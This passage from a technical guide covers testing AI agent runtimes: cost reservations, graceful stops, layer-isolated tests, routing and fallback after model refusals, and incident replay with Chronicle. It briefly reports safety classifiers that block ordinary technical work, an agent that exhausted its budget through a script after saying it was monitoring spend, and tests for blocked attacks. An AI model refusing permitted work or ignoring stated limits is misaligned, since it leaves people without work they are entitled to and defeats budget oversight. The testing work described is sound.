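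Two other entries show why a limit on steps can't replace a limit on money. In LangChain, a single image written into the prompt as text took up 254,201 tokens, about 31 times the model's limit. In Mastra, another agent framework, a component that monitors the agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens in one call. At $3 per million tokens, a call of that size would cost $6, twelve times the refund agent's budget, and it might not count as a step. The runtime therefore has to meter every model call, including those that summarise or monitor the run.

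### Reserving the cost before the call

A simple way to enforce a budget is to add up the costs after each call and stop once the total reaches the limit. A run can still go over the limit, because the runtime checks the total only after the money is spent. For example, if the refund agent has spent $0.495 of its $0.50 budget, the runtime allows another call. If that call costs $0.02, the run ends at $0.515.

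Khan ran a retry loop with a cap of two cents through five set-ups. Three limited the number of steps or turns, and two added up costs after each call. All five went over the cap in all 30 runs, while Khan's library, which checks before each call, never did. The 30 runs were nearly identical, so they count for little more than one. A separate set of 160 runs with more randomness is better evidence. In those runs, the library never exceeded the cap or refused a call it should have allowed.

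The library reserves money for each call in advance:

1. Compute the most that the call could cost, from the length of the prompt and the maximum length of the reply.
2. If the remaining budget can't cover this amount, refuse the call.
3. Otherwise, deduct the amount and send the call.
4. When the provider reports the actual usage, return the difference to the budget.

With made-up prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a call by the refund agent might look like this:

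```
              input            output
reserved      2,000 tokens     1,000 tokens    $0.0060 + $0.0150 = $0.0210
actual        1,600 tokens       300 tokens    $0.0048 + $0.0045 = $0.0093
returned                                                           $0.0117
```

Spending is guaranteed to stay within the budget only if the estimate is never too low. For OpenAI's models, Khan counts every byte of the request as a token, which overestimates the count because most tokens are several bytes long. For Anthropic's models, Khan doubles the estimate, because requests with nested tool schemas used up to 1.88 times as many tokens as expected. A new tool can therefore make an estimate too low, so whenever one is added, the suite should make a few real calls and check that none costs more than its reservation.

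### Four sub-agents and one budget

Suppose a larger agent has spent $0.90 of a $1.00 cap and starts four sub-agents at the same time. Each one checks the budget, finds $0.10 left and makes a call that costs $0.08. Every check was correct when it ran, but the total is now $1.22.

An atomic reservation prevents this. Atomic means that the check and the deduction form one step, which no other sub-agent can interrupt.

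```
Separate check          4 checks:   0.90 + 0.08 = 0.98   all pass
                        4 calls:    0.90 + 4 × 0.08 = 1.22

Atomic reservation      first:      0.90 + 0.08 = 0.98   proceeds
                        second:     0.98 + 0.08 = 1.06   refused
                        third:      0.98 + 0.08 = 1.06   refused
                        fourth:     0.98 + 0.08 = 1.06   refused
```

In Python, a lock around a few lines is enough:

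```
async def reserve(amount):
    async with budget.lock:
        if budget.used + amount > budget.cap:
            return False
        budget.used += amount
        return True
```

The lock covers only the bookkeeping, so calls that fit the budget can still run in parallel. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for an agent runtime, also distinguishes a preliminary check from a reservation, which sets part of the budget aside. It charges each operation to the process that performs it and to all of that process's ancestors, so a sub-agent can't bypass its parent's limit.

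Khan reproduced the race with three sub-agents that called Claude Haiku 4.5. In the first four rows below, a call cost 0.023 cents and the reservation was 0.031 cents.

| Set-up | Cap | Sub-agents allowed to call | Spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python counter without a lock | 0.060¢ | 3 of 3 | 0.069¢ | 30 of 30 |
| Python counter with a lock and reservation | 0.060¢ | 1 of 3 | 0.023¢ | 0 of 30 |
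| Rust library, budget split three ways | 0.060¢ | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust library, budget split three ways | 0.100¢ | 3 of 3 | 0.069¢ | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, shared budget with a lock and reservation | 0.060¢ | 1 of 3 | 0.001¢ | 0 of 30 |

The last set-up used a much shorter prompt, which explains its low cost. Khan designed the experiment to trigger the race, and the runs within each row were again nearly identical. The results show how the race works, but not how often it happens in practice.

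A correctly locked counter kept to the cap just as well as the library. The library's advantage is that the Rust compiler rejects code that copies a budget or spends it twice, so a programmer can't forget the lock. Most of the catalogued incidents come from Python projects, which have no such compiler check, so a test has to find the missing lock. In the third row, the cap had room for one more call, but splitting the budget in advance had left no sub-agent with a large enough share to make it.

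In a test for this race, the scripted model can hold each call open until all four sub-agents have either started a call or received a refusal. The test then checks that exactly one call started and that spending never passed $1.00.

### Costs that a reservation can miss

Providers charge for the tokens that reasoning models produce before their visible answer. Khan puts this hidden output at 5 to 50 times the visible output and warns that the usual limit on reply length doesn't bound it. A reservation based on that limit can therefore be far too low. Khan recommends first setting the provider's limit on reasoning tokens, then adding the cost of that many tokens to each reservation. With a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens, the refund agent's reservation in the example would rise from $0.021 to about $0.036.

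The last step of a reservation also relies on the provider's usage figures. If these are too low, the runtime returns too much money to the budget and then allows calls that it should refuse. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions for each level of under-reporting. When the provider reported half of the true usage, 666 sessions went over the cap, by 13.9% on average across all sessions. When it reported a fifth, all 1,000 sessions went over, by an average of 138%. Comparing the records with the actual bill after every third call reduced these figures to 593 sessions and 22.9%.

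Sometimes no usage figure arrives, such as when the runtime cancels a reply halfway through. *Agent libOS* returns a reservation only if it is certain that the call never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the full reserved amount. A test can use a fake price meter that returns no usage figure for one call and check that the whole reservation stays deducted.

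Limits set in the provider's account protect against some of these errors, because the agent's code can't bypass them. But Khan notes that they can't limit a single sub-agent or add up spending across several providers. A team can use them as a backup to the limit on each run.

### What a graceful stop requires

A run that stops within its budget can still leave a mess. In one catalogue entry about the step limit in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a maintainer conceded, "We don't have anything amazing here right now." For a test suite, a stop is graceful if it meets these conditions:

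- Once the run has reached a limit, the runtime starts no new model or tool call.
- Every action in flight either finishes or appears in the trace as unresolved.
- The runtime saves the state of the run.
- The user receives the partial result and the true reason for the stop.
- If someone resumes the run, no effect happens twice.

A run reaches its money limit when the next reservation no longer fits in the remaining budget, which usually happens before the whole budget is spent. If the model writes the closing message, the runtime has to set aside enough money for that call and count it as part of the budget. Ordinary code can instead write the message from the trace.

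The second condition matters most during a payment. Suppose the supervisor has approved the $140 refund and the run reaches its limit after sending the payment request but before getting an answer. If the runtime exits immediately, the shop may have paid without any record of it. The runtime should instead wait a short time for the payment service to answer. If no answer comes, it should mark the refund as unresolved, and a resumed run should first check with the payment service whether the money went out. Meanwhile, the message to the customer should say that the shop is checking the refund, since either "paid" or "not paid" could be false.

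Recording a payment as "unresolved" doesn't stop it from going through late. *Stop Means Stop* tested frameworks and found tools that still acted after a timeout. But the record does show the next run and the shop's staff what to check. The saved state needs to include the conversation, these unresolved actions, any open approval requests and the amount spent so far.

### Testing the stop

These tests use a scripted model that never finishes, so the run has to reach its limit. A fake price meter sets the cost of each call, and a fake clock lets the test move time forward without waiting.

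```
def endless(history):                        # scripted model
    return lookup_order(order=5512)

run = start(agent, endless, price_in_cents=3)
run.finish()
assert run.model_calls == 16                 # 48 cents; a 17th call makes 51
assert run.stop_reason == "money limit"

run = start(agent, endless, price_in_cents=1)
run.finish()
assert run.model_calls == 20                 # only 20 cents
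assert run.stop_reason == "step limit"
```

The two runs differ only in price, so a runtime that enforces just one of the limits will fail one of the runs. At five cents per call, the tenth call brings the total to exactly 50 cents, which the rule allows, and the eleventh must not start. The meter should count in whole units, as Khan's library does, because many programs compute $0.10 plus $0.20 as slightly more than $0.30 and would refuse a call that is within the limit.

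The remaining conditions need a fake payment service that the test can block. In the cases with a clock, the shop also limits each run to five minutes.

| Situation | Assertion |
|---|---|
| The clock passes five minutes between two steps | No further call starts, and the reason given is the time limit |
| The clock passes five minutes while an approved $140 payment is in flight, and the service then confirms it | The trace and the customer's message both show the refund as paid |
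| The same, but the service never answers | The trace shows the refund as unresolved, and the message doesn't claim that it failed |
| The money runs out after one of two approved refunds | The message says which refund went out and which didn't |
| A new process loads the saved state and resumes with a higher limit | The second refund goes out once, and the first isn't repeated |
| The runtime tries to summarise the conversation after the limit | The summary call doesn't start |

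For the first two conditions, the test can compare the trace with the logs of the fake model and the fake payment service. The wording of a closing message is harder to check if a model writes it. It's easier if ordinary code fills in the reason and the list of completed refunds, and the model writes only the rest.

### Warnings and forced answers

A runtime can also warn the model that its budget is running out. In *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested this at Baidu with an agent that answers questions about long videos. Each run has a limit of 125 internal steps, or about 42 tool calls. At 65%, 80% and 90% of the limit, the runtime adds a message with the remaining budget and an instruction to stop redundant checks and settle on an answer. When the budget can't cover another round of tool use, the runtime turns off all tools,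 so the model's final call has to produce text.

The test used 217 questions for which an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro had returned no answer. Another model, Kimi K2.6, then attempted the same questions with and without the warnings.

| | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without an answer | 32 of 217 | 0 of 217 |
| Correct answers | 35.0% | 43.8% |
| Average tokens per run | 47,500 | 42,000 |

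The 95% confidence interval for the gain in correct answers is 2.3 to 15.2 points. Each condition ran only once, on questions chosen because they tend to cause loops, so the gain on ordinary questions would probably be smaller. It's unclear how much of the gain comes from the warnings. Yang and colleagues write that the forced final call guarantees an answer in every run, yet 29 of the runs without warnings used up their budget and gave no answer, so those runs may have lacked the forced call as well as the warnings.

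More than half of the forced answers were still wrong. A guess does no harm in a video quiz, but the refund agent's forced reply should report the state of the case, not decide whether the customer gets the money. With the tools turned off, the model at least can't issue a refund in its last call.

In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had to manage a budget alone. The agents had to label millions of items, such as product listings, with 5 million tokens and ten hours per run. That was far too little to send each item to the model, so an agent had to build a method that used less of the budget, such as a small model or a program. The agents could check their remaining budget at any time and were warned in their instructions that the run would end when it was gone.

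The token limit ended 21 of the 60 runs, and in eight of those the agent hadn't delivered the required output file. Four of the eight were GPT-5.6 Sol runs. In one run, a summary of the model's reasoning mentioned monitoring the budget, but the agent then started a script that labelled thousands of samples through calls to the model, and the budget ran out soon afterwards.

A warning between the agent's turns might have come too late there, because the script was making the calls. The runtime would have to reserve money for calls made inside tools as well. It could also require the agent to produce a rough version of the output early and improve it while money remains. A test would stop the run after each step in turn and check that a usable file exists at every stop after the first version is written.

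### Stopping useful work too early

A strict limit also stops runs that would have succeeded. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs that had hit the token limit, with the limit still stated but no longer enforced. Claude Opus 5's average score at detecting AI-written text rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.6 Sol's average rose from 0.184 to 0.386 at extracting product details, but by only 0.074 at judging whether products matched a search. These were new runs, and each average comes from only two, so part of the change may be chance.

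In the video study, by contrast, raising the limit from 75 steps to 150 increased token use by 19% but made almost no difference to the share of correct answers, which stayed between 41.9% and 43.8%. Those questions were selected because an agent had got stuck on them, and more steps are of little use to an agent that repeats itself. The labelling agents, however, were often still building something when the money ran out.

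Cautious reservations add to the problem. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, although the median was 2.5 times. In a trial with 40 small tasks and a cap of five cents, the library allowed 22 tasks and refused 18, although the total spent was only 4.04 cents. The remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more tasks at the average cost. Asking the provider for an exact token count brings the reservation close to the real cost, but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

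If the cap is smaller than a single reservation, nothing runs. With a cap of about half a cent, Khan's library refused the first call in all 30 runs and so never overspent. The suite therefore needs an ordinary case, such as the $140 kettle refund, that must finish within the budget. That run cost $0.031, so a limit of $0.50 should stop only runs that have gone badly wrong.

If a run is still making progress when it reaches its limit, the runtime can save its state and let a person decide whether to raise the limit. The amount already spent has to count toward the new limit. If the refund agent stops at $0.48 and a supervisor raises the limit to $0.80, the resumed run may spend another $0.32. A runtime that resets its meter on resuming would allow another $0.80, for a total of $1.28. The fake price meter can detect this by adding up the cost of the calls made before and after the stop.

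## Tests without a model: an ordering agent checked layer by layer

The scripted tests so far start the whole agent and replace only its model. Much of a runtime is easier to test by calling one function directly and checking what it returns. In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe a suite of such tests for an agent that their company, Lumivate, built to take food and drink orders. The suite's 225 tests call no model and finish in 2.39 seconds, while a single live conversation with the agent takes a median of 73 seconds.

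### Layers and slices

The ordering agent handles a message in layers. It works out which products the customer means, picks a tool, plans the steps, and checks prices and allergens. Each function has its own group of tests, called a slice.

| Part of the agent | Cases | What the tests assert |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the message | 84 | The kind of message, the catalogue numbers of the products, the signals of what the customer wants |
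| Choosing a tool | 0 | The expected tool (no tests yet) |
| Planning | 32 | The sub-goals, the constraints, the decision to escalate |
| Safety, knowledge and memory | 23 | Prices, rejected products, allergen blocks, answers to common questions |
| Functions used throughout | 86 | Blocked attacks, rejected off-topic requests, rewritten queries, the contents of the prompt |
| Whole agent | 13 | Older end-to-end tests, which run separately |

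A safety test, for example, passes a basket and a price list to the pricing function, then checks the total and the rejected items. The refund agent's approval threshold suits the same treatment:

```
assert needs_approval(issue_refund(order=5512, amount=100.00)) == False
assert needs_approval(issue_refund(order=5512, amount=100.01)) == True
```

These tests show that the function gives the right answer, but not that the runtime calls it before paying. That takes a scripted run.

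### A baseline for each slice

Zhang and colleagues store the expected result of every slice in a file, which looks roughly like this:

```
slice         total   passed   rate   failed
escalation       16       16   1.00   none
allergens         6        6   1.00   none
routing           0        0   null   none
```

The build system blocks any merge that lowers a slice's pass rate. An empty slice gets `null` instead of 100%, so nobody can mistake a missing test for a passing one. Four of the 23 slices are empty, including the one for tool choice.

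The paper claims that removing tests can never raise the score, but this is true only when all the tests in a slice are removed. If a change breaks one of the 16 escalation tests and the developer deletes that test, the slice has 15 passes out of 15. The published comparison uses only pass rates, so it lets the change through. The gate should also compare the names of the tests with those in the baseline.

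A baseline also preserves any mistake in the behaviour it records. Zhang and colleagues point out that a pass means only that the behaviour hasn't changed, not that it is correct. The refund agent's invariants are less prone to this problem because they come from the shop's rules rather than the agent's past behaviour.

### Seven deliberate faults

To find out what the slices add, Zhang and colleagues broke seven functions, one at a time, and reran the suite. The case counts below are calculated from their percentages.

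| Fault | Failures in the function's own slice | Failures elsewhere | Drop in the overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 8 of 16 | 3 | 4.6 points |
| Find no intent signals | 5 of 20 | 5 | 4.2 points |
| Allow every attack | 12 of 19 | 0 | 5.0 points |
| Never reject off-topic requests | 4 of 11 | 0 | 1.7 points |
| Leave queries unrewritten | 12 of 15 | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Produce no sub-goals | 10 of 11 | 4 | 5.9 points |
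| Recognise no products | 20 of 21 | 43 | 26.5 points |

Switching off the off-topic check left the overall score above 98% but lowered the score on the tests for that check to 64%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an overall score hides such faults because a drop of a few points could be mistaken for noise.

That would be true of a score from live runs, but this suite gives the same result every time, so a gate that required all 238 tests to pass would have blocked all seven faults. The slices help a developer locate the fault, for example when the attack slice has 12 failures and the others have none. In five of the seven cases, the broken function's slice had the largest drop. In the other two it came second, behind a small slice that depends on the broken function.

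The result held on a second menu, from Starbucks in Singapore, with 16 new tests. All seven matching slices fell by at least 50 points, and six of the faults affected no other slice.

An early version of the experiment reported failures that didn't exist. It used one running copy of the agent for all the passes, so an order from one pass remained in the next and broke the tests that list orders. Zhang and colleagues noticed when they ran the suite twice with no fault and got different results. The refund agent's tests need a fresh copy of the shop for every run, and running them twice without changing anything is an easy way to check this.

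### Real faults that the suite missed

The ordering agent may not place an order until the customer confirms it. After several fixes to this rule, the agent stopped placing unconfirmed orders but also began ignoring confirmations. In about half of the exchanges from that period, the customer confirmed and no order followed. The scores a language model gave the conversations barely changed, and people found the problem only by reading every conversation.

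This is the loss of approved work that Deng and colleagues measured in CrewAI. A test that checks whether the agent places the order after a confirmation would catch it. That test belongs in the tool-choice slice, which is empty and no longer has the `null` that marked the gap.

Zhang and colleagues then restored two more old bugs from the project's history, and no slice's results changed. One bug had made the off-topic check reject legitimate questions about what the agent can do. All 11 tests in the slice for that check still passed, so marking empty slices doesn't reveal a missing case in a slice that already has tests.

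The suite therefore caught all seven faults its authors invented but would have missed all three real ones they describe in detail. They admit they can't yet claim that it locates unforeseen faults. The lesson for the refund agent is to add a test after every incident.

### Scripted and real turns in one test

Kohl and colleagues test at the next level up, where the parts of the agent work together. Their method uses traces, mocks and assertions. The mocks are scripted stand-ins for the model. The traces use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Each trace covers one user message and the agent's response, so a conversation produces several traces, linked by an identifier. A test of the refund agent's approval rule has to join them, because the supervisor may approve in one turn and the payment may follow in the next.

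One of their case studies is a prototype agent at BMW that helps drivers with their cars. In one test, the script supplies the start of the conversation, in which the agent offers to check the car, calls two tools to look up the vehicle and the customer, and reports that everything is fine. The driver then asks for winter tires and suggests Monday, and the real model takes over. The test passes if the trace contains a request for available appointments and a booking with the correct appointment number.

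The script reaches the point being tested every time, and only the last turns depend on the model. The shop could script a conversation up to the supervisor's rejection, then let the real model answer an angry customer and see whether it proposes the refund again. To test another language, a developer only has to translate the customer's words, because the expected tool calls stay the same.

The BMW test requires the booking to give "install winter tires" as the reason, which ties the test to the model's exact wording. Its assertions also check only that certain calls are present. Most of the refund agent's rules forbid something, so that agent's tests must also check that no other payment appears.

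The tests by Kohl and colleagues execute 96% of the agent's code. Measuring this coverage helps find code that no test runs, but a test can execute the payment function without checking whether anyone approved the payment. Kohl and colleagues report faster diagnosis and less manual testing, based on their experience and not on a controlled comparison.

### Routing and fallback

Routing rules decide which model or sub-agent handles a request. If ordinary code makes the decision, a table of requests and expected destinations is enough to test it. If a model decides, code usually handles at least the cases where the model fails. *AgentGate* (2026), a router that assigns requests to agents, combines a trained model with fixed rules:

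```
if the request has sensitive or unauthorized content:     escalate
elif it has steps in sequence and at least 2 candidates:  make a plan
elif the model failed and there are candidates:           call an agent
elif the model failed and there are none:                 answer directly
else:                                                     follow the model
```

A test can reach each branch with a made-up model output. The tests should also include requests that match two conditions, such as a sensitive request with several steps, because swapping the first two rules would change the outcome only for those requests. Under the third rule, a failed routing decision can still lead to an action, so the shop may prefer to send such requests to a person.

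A fallback is the route a request takes when the first model can't or won't answer. Tests often simulate an outage, but newer models can also trigger a fallback by refusing a request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, several current Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request, and the application can usually send the same request to another Claude model. The refusal arrives as a successful response with the stop reason "refusal", so a runtime that switches models only after an error would not switch after a refusal. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* warns that the classifiers sometimes block ordinary technical work, so a shop that sells laboratory equipment might use its fallback more often than it expects.

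Every model in the chain can also refuse. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tries up to three fallback models in order and returns the last refusal if all of them decline. It labels that refusal "content_filter", so code that checks only for "refusal" would miss it. A test should make every model in the chain refuse, then check that the run stops with a clear reason and makes no payment.

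The second model also needs the conversation so far. *ContinuityBench* (2026) tests this by switching from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one and asking a question that can be answered only from the earlier messages. For the refund agent, the tool results matter most. If the first model has already refunded $60 and the second model doesn't receive that result, the second model may refund the $60 again. With scripted models, the test can inspect what the second one receives.

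ContinuityBench also reports problems with a third provider, which accepted only 15 requests a minute. With 100 conversations running at once, retries piled up. Attempts on every model in the chain should therefore count toward the same budget, each at that model's own price.

Whether the fallback keeps the approval and denial rules depends on where they are checked. A check in front of the payment tool covers every route, but a new route can lack a check that is attached to a particular model or route. CodSpeed's *fix(proxy): model-level guardrails not executing for non-streaming post_call* lists a fix for this kind of problem in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many providers. Checks attached to a model had not run when its reply arrived all at once instead of piece by piece.

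The refund agent's suite can repeat its main tests on each route, using the paired runs from the denial tests:

```
for route in ["standard", "simple complaints", "fallback"]:
    assert payments_after("reject",  route) == []
    assert payments_after("approve", route) == [refund(order=5512, amount=140)]
    assert customer_after_deletion_attempt(route) == customer_before
```

For the fallback route, the scripted first model should return a refusal, so that the test also covers the code that switches models.

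### The refund agent's suite

The shop now has enough material for a suite of thirteen tests, most of them with several cases.

| Test | Main assertion |
|---|---|
| **Function checks** | |
| `approval_threshold` | A refund of $100 needs no approval, and one of $100.01 does |
| `schemas` | Each schema accepts a good call and rejects a bad one, and all open approvals still fit |
| `route_table` | Each kind of complaint goes to the intended model |
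| **Scripted runs** | |
| `approve_reject_pair` | The $140 goes out after an approval and stays put after a rejection |
| `two_refunds_one_approval` | Of two refunds proposed together, only the approved one goes out, and only after the approval |
| `changed_amount` | An approval of $140 never releases $900 |
| `deletion_refused` | Neither a direct call, a sub-agent nor another tool can delete a customer |
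| `bad_call_blocked` | A malformed call has no effect, and the corrected call pays once |
| `budget_stop` | The run stops at $0.50 or 20 steps, whichever comes first |
| `payment_in_flight` | After a stop during a payment, the resumed run doesn't pay twice |
| `same_rules_every_route` | Approvals, rejections and the deletion ban work on all routes |
| `fallback_history` | The fallback model receives all earlier tool results |
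| **Live runs** | |
| `past_complaints` | The real model resolves 20 old complaints correctly, and every trace satisfies the invariants |

The number of live tasks follows an Anthropic course page, which recommends 20 to 50 real tasks from recent work, each with its accepted outcome. One pass runs each complaint once, which is too few runs to estimate how often the model fails.

| Change | Function checks | Scripted runs | Live runs |
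|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | all | all | all 20 complaints |
| Model version | all | all | all 20, on each route that uses the model |
| Tool or schema | all | all | complaints that need the tool, or all 20 if its description changed |
| Routing rule | all | all | complaints that now take another route |
| Limit | all | all | the longest complaints, if the limit went down |
| Runtime library | all | all | all 20 |
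| Time for a full pass | 1 second | 20 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Model charges for a full pass | $0 | $0 | $0.62 |

The times and costs are estimates. The first column assumes 100 cases at the ordering agent's 10 milliseconds each, and the second assumes 200 runs at a tenth of a second each. The live figures use the kettle run's cost of $0.031 and the ordering agent's 73 seconds, with five runs at a time.

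A prompt edit can't change what a scripted model does, but the team runs the scripted tests anyway. They take 20 seconds, and running them every time means nobody has to decide whether a change affects only the prompt. The live runs start only if the other two groups pass, an order that Kohl and colleagues also recommend.

### Selecting tests by what changed

Selecting which tests to run after a change is worthwhile when the tests are slow or expensive, which in this suite means the live runs. A selection method is safe if it never leaves out a test that the change could cause to fail. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) avoids selection by keeping a small fixed suite and running all of it after any change to the model, the prompts or the search ranking, and after major updates to the documents.

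Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, propose a way to search a larger suite for regressions. They tested it on a coding agent with 500 tasks, in four steps:

1. Run all the tasks on the old version, and group those on which the agent behaved similarly and mostly had the same outcome. This gave 52 or 60 groups.
2. After a change, run one to four tasks from each group.
3. From the results and the logs, predict whether each group got worse, got better or stayed the same.
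4. Test the groups in order, starting with those that probably got worse.

Step 2 takes between 52 and 240 runs instead of 500. The full results also show why a team might look at groups at all:

| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different model family | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Newer model, same family | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
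| First prompt edit | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second prompt edit | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

In three of the four changes, the agent improved overall while some groups got worse. Muse and colleagues count a group as worse if it has even one more failure than before, so some of these declines may be due to chance.

When they trained the predictor on three of the changes and tested it on the fourth, it found between 66% and 88% of the groups that had got worse. Its ranking beat a random order by 8% to 49% on a measure of how early the affected groups appear. Reporting the best of twelve variants for each change inflates these figures somewhat. They tested only prompt and model changes, and leave tools for future work.

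A method that misses at least 12% of the affected groups isn't safe, but it can still help decide which live tasks to run first. It doesn't justify skipping `approve_reject_pair`, which takes less than a second.

A language model asked to pick the relevant tests may also omit one that would have failed, according to *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of coding agents. The survey finds that most agents select tests this way, and that the available methods that analyse Python code instead can miss failing tests too.

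Selecting tests by which files changed is simpler, but it depends on a complete list of the files that matter. Anthropic's example runs the suite every night and whenever someone edits the agent's instructions, settings or tests, so a change anywhere else isn't tested until the nightly run. An edit can also break tests for other parts of the agent. In the ordering agent, a fault in the intent signals broke five of their own tests and five in the slice that answers common questions. Selection by file could also miss a renamed `issue_refund`, because the file containing the approval rule stays the same.

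The refund agent should therefore run everything, including all 20 complaints, in these situations:

- The model, the runtime or a shared library has changed.
- Someone has edited the test harness, the baseline or the selection rules.
- Behaviour has changed and nobody knows why, for example after an unannounced update by a provider.
- A release combines several changes that the team tested separately.

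A nightly full run limits how long a wrong selection can go unnoticed.

### Redundant and rarely triggered gates

A team may still object that the errors such gates catch don't justify the work they add. Meiklejohn (2026) gives a good example in *The Tax on the Happy Path*. To control the AI agents that write code for a project called Zabriskie, Meiklejohn required a permit with every change. The permit listed the files the agent was allowed to edit, the risk level and the tests offered as evidence. Riskier changes also needed a proof file, which the agent produced by running those tests.

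In the last 100 runs of the build system, about a week of work, the gate failed four times. Each time, a listed test had failed, and the ordinary test jobs failed on the same change for the same reason. The proof also expired whenever the agent merged in other people's work, so the agent had to run the tests again, sometimes five or six times for one change. Meiklejohn removed the gate.

The decision was sensible, but the numbers justify removing only one of the gate's two parts, the proof. It repeated tests that other jobs ran anyway, so it could hardly ever find anything new. The other part checked which files an agent could edit, and nothing else did this. It found no violations in 100 runs, but if one change in 200 broke the rule, a sample of 100 would contain no violation 61% of the time. The agents may also have kept to their permits because the gate existed. Meiklejohn doesn't claim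 that all gates are useless, but asks whether a gate catches failures that other checks miss and whether it is less of a burden than the failures it prevents.

A week of build results can't answer the first question for a rule that people seldom break. Deliberate faults can, and *Chronicle* uses them on the guards that developers add after an incident. For the refund agent, the team removes one protection at a time in a copy of the code and notes which tests fail:

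| Fault | Tests that fail |
|---|---|
| The runtime ignores the supervisor's answer and pays | `approve_reject_pair`, `two_refunds_one_approval`, `same_rules_every_route` |
| The fallback route skips the approval check | `same_rules_every_route` |
| An approval covers the order but not the amount | `changed_amount` |
| A resumed run repeats an unresolved payment | `payment_in_flight` |

`same_rules_every_route` may pass for years, but it should stay because it is the only test that detects the second fault. A test is a candidate for removal if other tests also detect every fault it detects, as long as the list of faults is reasonably complete.

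The same experiment works on the rules themselves. In an invented example from Anthropic's course, a developer at an insurance company shortens the coding agent's instructions and deletes a line that forbids logging whole responses. The line looks redundant because other checks already keep fields marked as personal out of the logs. But one unmarked field contains free text, which in the test includes a customer's name and phone number. Only the deleted line kept that field out of the logs, so the suite fails and the developer restores the line.

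Meiklejohn's second question is about cost, and the two parts of the permit gate differed here too. Comparing a list of edited files with a list of allowed ones takes a fraction of a second, while the proof took several minutes each time. The refund agent's scripted tests are closer in speed to the file comparison. At 50 changes a week, they use about 17 minutes of computing time, so preventing one mistaken $140 refund would pay for many weeks of tests. The larger expense is developers' time, since someone has to update the tests when the tools change and investigate every false alarm.

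## Recorded incidents turned into regression tests: Chronicle

A test for a past incident has to recreate the situation that went wrong. This is difficult with an agent because the model may not repeat its mistake. In *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It*, Chawla and Koul (2026) describe a developer who copies the prompt from the logs, sends it to the same model ten more times and gets a good answer every time. The two Microsoft engineers wrote Chronicle, which records the failed run so that a test can replay the mistake.

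Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem, because runs can still differ, and even a repeatable model could consistently give the same wrong answer.

### Recording a run

According to the paper *Chronicle*, the tool records a run at its boundaries, the points where a second run could go differently. These are calls to the model, calls to tools and routing decisions. A developer marks each of these functions with a one-line annotation. Every time the run crosses a boundary, Chronicle saves the input, the output and details such as the model version. A recording of the kettle refund would contain roughly this:

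```
crossing          input                         output
agent[1]          the complaint                 call lookup_order(5512)
lookup_order[1]   order=5512                    kettle, $140
agent[2]          the history so far            call issue_refund(5512, 140)
issue_refund[1]   order=5512, amount=140        paid
agent[3]          the history so far            message to the customer
```

The number in brackets counts the crossings of each boundary, so `agent[2]` is the second model call. Saving one crossing takes about 23 microseconds, which is negligible next to a model call.

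Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a simpler method, which saves requests to the AI provider with their replies and later returns the saved replies for free. This makes the model's replies repeatable, but it can miss tools that run inside the agent's own program, because they may never send a network request. Chronicle can record these tools because it wraps their functions.

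The recording is only as complete as the annotations. If a developer forgets to mark a function that reads the clock or a database, that function runs again during the replay, and nothing warns the developer that its result has changed.

### Full replay and cut-point replay

In a full replay, every boundary returns its recorded output, so no model or tool runs. This tests the code between the boundaries, such as the code that extracts the tool call from the model's reply.

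In a cut-point replay, the developer chooses which crossings run live with new code, while the others return their recorded outputs. The new code therefore receives exactly the input that caused the incident.

Chronicle borrows this idea from Temporal, the durable-execution engine that Khan also tested. Temporal's *Safely deploying changes to Workflow code* recommends running changed code against the recorded histories of real workflows before a release. In its example, a program fetches up to 100 workflows from the previous ten hours and stops with an error if the new code is incompatible with any of them. This checks only compatibility, so a Chronicle test adds an assertion about whether the workflow did the right thing.

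### The trade incident

Chawla and Koul's main example is a hypothetical agent that trades shares. A user asks the agent to sell about $1,000 of Acme stock, which trades at $190 a share. The model should work out that this is about five shares, but it copies 1000 into the quantity field. The tool `place_order` then sells 1,000 shares for $190,000. The broker's system reports success within 30 milliseconds and raises no alert, because 1000 is a valid quantity.

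To prevent a repeat, the developer adds a guard to `place_order`, a check that refuses any order whose total value exceeds a cap. The test then replays the incident:

| Step | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `agent[1]` plans the trade | Recording | Sell 1,000 shares of Acme |
| `place_order[1]` handles the order | Live, with the new code | The guard refuses |
| `agent[2]` writes the reply | Live | A message to the user |

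In simplified form:

```
run = replay(trace, live=["place_order[1]", "agent[2]"])

assert run.from_recording("agent[1]")
assert run.ran_live("place_order[1]")
assert run.result("place_order[1]").blocked
assert run.shares_sold == 0
```

The model makes the same mistake in every replay, and the test passes only if the tool refuses the order. On the old code, the order goes through and the test fails. The first two assertions check that the test used the recorded mistake and the new tool.

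Chawla and Koul warn that a live step has real side effects. Running this test against the old code would sell 1,000 shares again unless `place_order` is connected to a fake broker.

The test can also replay the recorded reply to the second model call, which avoids paying for a real model. But that reply was written after a completed sale, so it would report a sale that the guard has just refused. A test that replays it shouldn't check the final message to the user.

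### Why the tool has to run

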